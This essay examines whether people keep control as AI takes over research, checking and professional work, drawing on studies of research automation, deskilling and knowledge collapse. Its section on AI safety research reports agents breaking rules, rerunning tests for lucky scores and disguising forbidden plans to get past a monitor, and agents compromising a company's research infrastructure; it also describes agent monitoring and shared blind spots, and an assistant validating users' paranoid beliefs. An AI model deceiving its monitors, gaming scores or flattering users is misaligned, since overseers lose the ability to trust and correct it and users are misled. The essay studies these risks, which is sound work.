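The case also complicates the model of Aghion and Tirole, in which the danger comes from a superior who doesn't know enough. Lawyers, compliance officers and tribunal members all knew that something was wrong, but the people who could have stopped the scheme either didn't learn of it or didn't act on it. A licensing office could have the same problem even with a full staff of experts checking its software, if nobody had to act on what they found.

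Robodebt's software had no aims, could not persuade anyone, and applied one rule that fits in a sentence. The people who exposed the scheme could do the whole calculation by hand, and it still took them four years to stop it. A modern AI system might avoid Robodebt's mistake, since it could read a claimant's payslips and notice that she had worked for only half the year. If it made a different mistake, that might be much harder to find, because the system's reasons could involve hundreds of details and vary from case to case.

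## Who directs science when AI systems do the research?

The food additive limit that the licensing office enforces depends on several stages of research: choosing what to test, running the tests, checking the results, paying for the work and deciding how to use it. AI systems could take over any of these stages without taking over the others. The best evidence so far comes from AI research, because the companies that build the most capable systems also use them heavily. Other sciences may change more slowly, since software can't shorten a two-year feeding trial to a month.

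### Choosing the question

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). As evidence, OpenAI sorted the text that its researchers' coding agents produced into six kinds of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents did more of every kind in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

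This is weaker evidence than it looks, because decisions take few words to write down. "Drop the additive and test the packaging instead" is eight words, while the code to analyse either study might run to thousands of lines. A system that chose every project in the company would still write mostly code. A count of how often researchers changed their plans because of an agent's proposal would be more useful.

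Anthropic has studied the smaller choice of what to do next in a research session. Its best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, gentic.news reports. Anthropic still thought people were better at choosing which problems matter and recognising a dead end. But a researcher who repeatedly takes good advice about the next step may end up doing very different research from what she would have done alone.

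### Doing the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates the company's research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

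Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. The ratings may well overstate Claude's share, but a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too, so it can't easily explain so large a rise. Changes in how staff write about their work, or in the rating model, might explain some of the rise. The word "leads" is also easy to misread, because Claude can lead a task that a person chose, supervised and could have cancelled.

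OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, though this measures how long the agents ran rather than how much they achieved. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

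Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model can handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

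The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors nevertheless rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

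The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way. A second attempt at one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving a known score. If it mostly consists of improving known scores, people could remain the better judges of what to study while AI systems determine how fast AI development moves.

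### Has the research become faster?

Anthropic once estimated that AI would double the company's pace only if productivity gains were roughly ten times larger than those it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes this estimate and disputes it, guessing that making people's labour about five times faster would be enough.

The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. METR very tentatively attributes about 80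 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7.

The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

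METR found that the research advanced mainly through people working with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR considers these quick answers very weak evidence, but even if they were right about some tasks, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. Suppose AI makes a share $p$ of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

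$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/12}$$

which equals 2 when $p$ is about 55 per cent. The other 45 per cent of the original work would now take up about 91 per cent of the time. If it consisted mostly of choosing experiments and judging results, the researchers would spend nearly all their time directing the work, which sounds like a gain in control. But those decisions, like the signature in the licensing office, would then be the obvious delay to cut.

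### What a machine-checked proof certifies

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many of them with machine-checked proofs. Mathematics is the subject in which people can hand over most of the checking to software. Authors of ordinary proofs skip steps and leave readers to fill them in. For a machine-checked proof, the author, human or AI, writes the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, however long the proof is.

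If the kernel accepts a proof and has no bug, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. But the statement may not mean what the paper's title claims. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero, because this convention avoids many special cases. Lean will therefore accept a proof that $1/0 = 0$. The proof is correct under that definition, but a reader who assumed the usual meaning of division would be misled. An author could also prove an impressive theorem about every object that meets ten conditions when no such object exists.

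Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though not the proof. At one working day per manuscript, one expert would need about three years to read 722 manuscripts. That is far less work than refereeing every argument by hand, and many experts could share it. Any manuscript without a machine-checked proof still needs a referee to check its argument by hand.

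Even a correct proof of the right statement may leave mathematicians dissatisfied. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The mathematician William Thurston later argued that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. In his view, people wanted to understand why four colours were enough, and a long list of cases didn't help them.

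That understanding also gives mathematicians influence over their subject's direction. Someone who sees why a theorem holds can guess which similar statements are true and where else the method might work, while someone who has only the certificate can use the theorem safely but may have to ask the AI system what to try next. This dependence is avoidable, since anyone can take a formal proof apart and the system that found it might explain it well. But the kernel can approve a proof that nobody has explained, and a company that wants many proved theorems has little reason to wait for an explanation.

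Most sciences have nothing like a kernel, but AI systems can now do one useful part of the checking by rerunning a study's code on its data to see whether they get the published numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this where AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered it fifteen months later. For the food additive, this check would catch a mistake in the statistics, but not that somebody had mixed up two cages of rats.

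### Peer review, credit and money

Scientists usually rely on peer review to decide which results deserve attention, but it was already unreliable before AI. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the review.

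Such a noisy test is easy to beat when papers cost little to produce. If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, and it can announce only that one. Outsiders can learn little from an acceptance if they don't know how many papers were submitted. In 2025 the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three AI-generated papers to a conference workshop and disclosed all three. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

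Reviewers use AI too. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in late 2025 that AI had fully written about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. The company benefits from such findings, and detectors make mistakes. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered fatal, but listed them among minor complaints. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Since both papers were poor, the experiment couldn't show whether the harsher AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

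It has also become harder to tell who made a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. How much credit Claude deserves depends on what it would have proposed without those findings. Similar ideas alone don't prove that one side borrowed from the other, since the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues arrived at hypotheses like those in papers they hadn't seen.

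Credit affects who directs science because funders use it to decide whom to support. If they credit an AI system with a laboratory's insight, they may pay for more computing and let go of the people who knew which enzyme was worth four years' work. If scientists present an AI system's ideas as their own, funders will overestimate how much of the thinking people still do.

Some funders have tried to keep AI out of funding decisions. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to assess grant applications. In 2025 it limited each researcher to six applications a year, after some had used AI to submit very large numbers. The limit protects reviewers' time. A panel with ten times as many applications would be tempted to let software draw up the shortlist, which would give the software control of the research agenda.

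Inside an AI company, computing power is as important as grant money, and managers can still redirect it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for that class of model fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. The restriction took effect, which is good evidence that managers had control over the work. But growth in work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so managers who wanted less research overall would have needed a different order.

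### When AI systems work on AI safety

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Handing this research over to AI is a special case because people will rely on the results when deciding whether to trust the next generation of systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could do this research on ten known faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

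For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way of training a small model, and wrote a short paper about the method before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, a separate program scored it, and the other agents could build on the result. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

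$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 60 to 80 per cent on an honesty test would close half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across three to five tests. That mean is zero if even one score fails to improve, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving the model on just one test.

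The top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the participants couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check that the model had kept its other abilities.

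Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human guidance may no longer add much once people have set a measurable goal. But people had chosen the ten faults, selected the tests and written the rules, and the agents would have worked just as hard on a badly chosen test. The agents also tended to converge on one approach when left alone. On the problem of agreeing with mistaken users, 98 per cent of the methods had the model learn from its own better answers.

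The agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a method that the study reported. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also did the final check of each suspected case, so a type of cheating that the model tends to overlook could have gone unnoticed both by the agents and in the final check.

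Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think such shared blind spots could mislead people even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Raising a score on an honesty test is crisp, but deciding what that score implies about a much more capable model, in situations nobody can safely test, is fuzzy. Human judgement about this may be systematically wrong, and training an AI system on people's approval would then teach it to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

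Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests, each of which would miss a dangerous flaw one time in five. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten share a blind spot, perhaps because copies of one system designed them, the chance that they all miss the flaw is slightly over 5 per cent. A reviewer who found no fault in any single test but assumed they were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly half a million.

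Human researchers share assumptions as well. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Later experiments corrected them, but an overconfident safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This argument is about what could happen, so Chen and colleagues' success does not refute it. Their success also provides little evidence about the harder tasks, because they deliberately chose faults that existing tests can measure.

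### Deciding what to do with the results

People still decide whether to use what the research produces, and have recently used that power. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it trained its models, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. The software didn't prevent the shutdown, and the research organisation slowed down as its managers intended.

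However, someone can only make such a decision if they know there is a problem. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before it happened. It blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and that review passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. Staff could hardly read every flagged record, so they depend on AI to choose the right ones.

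Companies also judge for themselves what the evidence means. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier assessment of the risks from automated research and found that the assessment didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that showed little about the overall risk. After METR's November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

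In AI research, much of the daily work and a growing part of the checking have moved to AI systems. People still choose the main goals, control the computing power and decide what to release. Bowkis and colleagues expect that researchers could eventually be left with a role like a funding body's, reading reports and deciding which projects to support. Funding bodies influence science, but they usually ask other scientists in the field to judge the reports.

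## Could people take the work back?

A funding body that stops trusting its reviewers can ask other scientists, as long as there are some. Similarly, the licensing director can hand even 99 per cent of cases to her software and lose little control, as long as she can still return them to people. If she can't, she has to accept what the software does or bargain with the company that supplies it.

This option helps her even if she never uses it. A supplier that knows the office could manage without its software has a reason to fix the faults she complains about. She can also experiment more safely, because a mistake would mean a bad year rather than the loss of the office. But being able to reverse a decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Australian ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time, and it still ran for four years.

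To take the work back, the office would need:

- People who can do it now, or who did it recently enough to pick it up again.
- Trainees to replace those people when they retire, and somewhere to teach them.
- Records that a person can follow. A new caseworker has to be able to see why the last forty care homes passed or failed.
- The legal right. The contract may allow the director to cancel, but a law that promises every applicant an answer within a day could make human casework illegal in practice.
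- A cost the institution can survive. A public office may get away with a year of delays, while a company whose competitors keep their AI systems may not.

Lacking any one of these can be enough to prevent the return, but some losses are much worse than others. Suppose quick decisions have attracted so many applicants that the office now handles 30,000 cases a year instead of 10,000. At the old rate of 250 cases each, it would need 120 caseworkers. Suppose also that an experienced caseworker can train two beginners at a time, and that training takes eighteen months. The number of competent people then triples every eighteen months, so an office that starts with $n$ of them has

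$$n \times 3^k$$

after $k$ rounds of training. With forty caseworkers left, the office has its 120 after a year and a half. With four, it has 108 after four and a half years. With none, it has none however long it waits, unless it can borrow a teacher from somewhere else. Losing the first thirty-six people costs the office about three years, and losing the last four could cost it the option altogether.

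The reason for taking the work back also affects how hard it is. If the software is merely expensive, the director can keep it running while the trainees learn. But if she thinks it is approving dangerous care homes, she may have to switch it off on the first day, with 30,000 applicants waiting.

Managers may not notice how much ability they have lost. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how plausible AI output convinces them that they have replaced a skill, so they hire fewer people, and the loss becomes obvious only when something unusual breaks. The paper reviews existing research and has no new data on how often this happens. In one trial it cites, METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools on projects they knew well, but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since and may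 no longer slow programmers down, but people who misjudge how a tool affects their work could also misjudge how they would cope without it.

### Do experts lose their skill?

Boudreaux expected the end state in RAND's model to last partly because people lose skills once machines do the work. The best evidence on this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

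Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

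Other things changed besides the doctors' skill. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients in the second period may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and the doctors may have been busier. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking at the bowel wall, which could affect the result considerably.

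The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, also below the 28.4 per cent they had found alone a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. Deskilling could explain a decline in both groups if the software made up for only part of the lost skill, but so could a change in the patients. Most of the fall also came from five doctors whose rate dropped from an unusually high 37.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent, and unusually high rates tend to come down on their own.

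A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is cruder than a measure that relies on laboratory analysis. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after AI was about the same as the rate before it.

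Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish decline might therefore be temporary. This fits the explanation Budzyń and colleagues prefer, that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. A doctor who has stopped concentrating can start again much sooner than one who has forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to do worse without it.

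A Japanese study casts doubt on even a temporary effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports three years of results from a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, and gains from three years of practice could have hidden a small loss of skill. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked for studies of skill loss among clinicians who use AI and found direct evidence only in the Polish study.

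So the evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is weak, and it is probably an even weaker guide to the licensing office. All these doctors continued to steer the camera and look at the screen themselves, usually for months or a few years. An inspector whom the office replaced ten years ago has not inspected a commercial kitchen since. Nobody has tested how well a profession resumes work it has handed over entirely to AI, because no profession has gone without its work for long enough.

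### Where would new experts come from?

Even experts who keep their skills eventually retire. In *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, firms may be cutting the jobs in which people used to learn, while the rest of the workforce looks much the same.

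The cause of the decline in entry-level hiring is disputed. The decline that Frank and his co-authors studied began before ChatGPT came out. Remote work is another proposed explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are done entirely at a computer, so people can do them from home, and employers may not want to train beginners over video calls. Comparing equally exposed jobs at home and in the office would help to separate the two explanations. If entry-level hiring had fallen equally in both, remote work would be an unlikely cause.

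A gap of this size would also take a long time to make experts scarce. Suppose people work in a profession for 40 years, and the number who join each year drops by 19 per cent and stays there. After 20 years the profession is about 10 per cent smaller, and it never shrinks by more than 19 per cent. If nobody joins, it halves in 20 years, and its youngest members are then in their forties. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment requires recruitment to nearly stop in almost every profession, and the Stanford figure is far from that.

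Employers have a reason to let recruitment of beginners fall further than is good for them collectively. Each firm would like experienced staff in fifteen years' time but would prefer another firm to train them, because a beginner it pays to train may leave for a competitor. Beginners used to cover part of the cost of their training by doing simple work, such as checking that an application was complete, but software now does that work for almost nothing.

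### When nobody needs to learn

The same problem could affect what a whole society knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), models how AI that gives good advice could weaken the knowledge that good decisions depend on.

In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is shared, like the principles of food safety. Context-specific knowledge is about the case at hand, like the layout of one restaurant's kitchen. Each makes the other more useful. An inspector who studies a difficult kitchen also learns a little about kitchens in general, and that knowledge eventually reaches other inspectors. She does it for her own case and gets almost none of the wider benefit, so even before AI arrives, inspectors study less than would be best for everyone.

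AI then advises the inspector on the particular case. She sensibly puts less effort into studying it, because the advice already gives her most of what she wanted from that effort. But less study also produces less new general knowledge, and the old knowledge goes out of date as food, equipment and diseases change. Once there is little general knowledge, people gain less from studying a case, so they study even less.

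A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can lead to a tipping point. Let $G$ be the amount of general knowledge, from 0 to 1, and let $a$ be the accuracy of the AI's advice, also from 0 to 1. Each year,

$$G_{\text{next}} = 0.9\,G + 0.1\,(1-a)\,\frac{G^2}{G^2 + 0.09}$$

A tenth of the knowledge goes out of date every year, and people's learning replaces some of it. People learn less as $a$ rises or when $G$ is low.

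| Accuracy of AI advice ($a$) | Level at which knowledge can hold steady | Knowledge collapses if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Above 0.40 | None above zero | Any level |

More accurate AI lowers the level of knowledge that people can sustain and raises the level below which their knowledge collapses. If the AI is accurate enough, knowledge falls to zero whatever its starting level. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, provided that people's effort responds strongly enough to AI.

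Suppose AI becomes so good that nobody bothers to learn, and knowledge starts at 0.90 and shrinks by 10% a year. After 20 years it is about 0.11, and if people gave up AI then, they would slowly recover what they had lost. After 21 years it is just under 0.10, and giving up AI no longer helps because too little knowledge is left to make learning worthwhile, though people would see nothing unusual that year.

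In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, more accurate AI advice improves today's decisions, but the loss of general knowledge makes later ones worse. Welfare generally rises with accuracy at first and then falls, so the best AI for society is less accurate than it could be. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary ban on this kind of AI advice followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. The simplified version shows why a limit alone may not be enough. If knowledge has dropped to 0.15, limiting accuracy to 0.35 comes too late, because the tipping point at that accuracy is 0.20. People would have to do without AI until knowledge rose above 0.20, and could then use the limited version safely.

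It would be hard to persuade a hospital to use deliberately worse advice. A less painful remedy is to pool what people learn, for instance through public forums and professional networks. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

How seriously to take the danger depends largely on how much people reduce their effort when AI does well. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured this. If professional rules or curiosity keep people learning, knowledge may decline without collapsing. They also discuss the evidence most often cited for the model, a study of the programming forum Stack Overflow, where questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be working out fewer problems for themselves, or they may be discussing problems in private chats, where researchers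 can't count them. People who save time on one problem may also spend it on a harder one and share what they find.

The model also leaves out older people, since each generation in it makes its choices and then disappears. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that generations overlap, and that including this would change the model's main results about stability. A retired inspector can preserve knowledge through a decade in which nobody else acquires it, but she can pass it on only if somebody wants to learn it, and her presence doesn't ensure that anyone will.

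AI might produce general knowledge itself, as the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI published suggest. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which AI systems generate their own data. Knowledge then settles above zero, but the rest of the argument still holds unless those data can fully replace what people would have discovered. Control also depends on who holds the knowledge. If only AI systems understood a society's excellent food science, its decisions might be very good, but that knowledge wouldn't help its inspectors take over the work.

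### Would people want the work back?

People who could take a decision back may prefer not to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were from Anthropic. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They used AI models to rate the conversations, mainly for the potential for each of these, because a chat transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are.

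Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that spies or relatives were plotting against them. Other users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and some regretted it afterwards. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

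The trend comes from a different set of conversations, on which users chose to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that year, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude may have changed, but so may the people who gave feedback or how much they trusted Claude. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This suggests that people may not take back their decisions as soon as AI starts to make them badly, though users who rate an answer on the spot haven't yet lived with the consequences.

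None of this shows whether institutions are losing control. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a user had forgotten how to do a task or whether anyone else in her office could still do it. Their definition also concerns what happens to a person rather than what she can do. A caseworker who asks for a draft refusal, gets an accurate one and agrees with it would count as fully empowered. If every caseworker did the same for ten years, the office might be unable to function without the software, even though no single conversation had gone wrong. Conversely, a user who lets Claude run her love life may still be very good at her job.

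### Skills that people can afford to lose

Societies have dropped many skills without regret. Few people can shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and hardly anyone is less free as a result. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about sailors who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement.

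People also took back navigation by the stars. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring it in the late 1990s and began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS satellites. This was fairly easy because merchant officers had never stopped learning the method, it was in textbooks, and the stars had not changed. Food safety inspection would be harder to take back, since inspectors who returned after fifteen years would find new equipment, new ingredients and perhaps kitchens that other software had designed.

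Some professions use drills to maintain skills that are rarely needed. Airline pilots leave most of a normal flight to the autopilot, but regularly practise engine failures and other emergencies in a simulator. This works well for emergencies that somebody has thought of. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. The investigators recommended more practice in flying by hand at high altitude, which the pilots had not trained for. Judgement is also harder to drill than flying, because an instructor can tell within minutes whether a pilot has landed safely, but may need years to find out whether a trainee judged a care home correctly.

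AI could make it easier to train new experts. In a study led by Brynjolfsson, customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant performed better during its outages than they had before using it, so they had apparently learned from it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, by contrast, found more polyps while the software pointed them out but kept no clear advantage afterwards. This may be because the assistant suggested wording that agents could remember and reuse, while the polyp detector only drew a box on the screen. Neither system was designed mainly to teach, and one that was might do much better.

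If AI could train a caseworker in three months instead of eighteen, the office with four people left would have 108 after nine months. That would be enough if the director wanted to leave an overpriced supplier. It would help less if she had begun to doubt the system's judgement, because the trainees would have learned from it. She could have a competitor's system teach them, or check their decisions against evidence that no AI had produced, such as how many people fell ill after eating in the restaurants they approved.

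## Would institutions still serve people they no longer need?

If people could not take the work back, they would have to rely on institutions that no longer needed their work to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on this. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer these institutions by voting, boycotting companies or choosing one product over another. Second, the institutions depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences, which gives those in charge a reason to keep everyone else reasonably healthy and content.

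Institutions' dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has always been there. The paper's example is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because thousands of people, from farmers to baristas, earn a living by producing it, and she can pay for it mainly because she earns a living too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour.

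The paper makes six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them and partly because they rely on human work and thought.
3. If they rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
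5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

People could lose influence over institutions that no longer need their work. Strikes, for example, give workers little leverage if software can replace them. The effect on votes is less clear, because a citizen who loses her job can still vote. Most of the disagreement is therefore about why governments respect votes.

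The argument about culture is the most speculative. Ideas have always spread through people, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a few. If AI systems wrote, chose and passed on most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers. But as long as a company that publishes such material gets its income from human customers, it has a reason to care what they like.

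### What governments need from citizens

Kulveit and colleagues take the historical part of their argument from the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers needed money and men for their wars. A king could send soldiers to collect a tax, but merchants could hide their silver or move away, and peasants could revolt, so bargaining was often easier. In return for paying, taxpayers got a say in how the king raised and spent the money. In *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), Wiens, Poast and Clark explain why such bargains produced lasting institutions. A king can easily break a promise to spend the money well, but people have more reason to believe him if an assembly can refuse him next year's tax.

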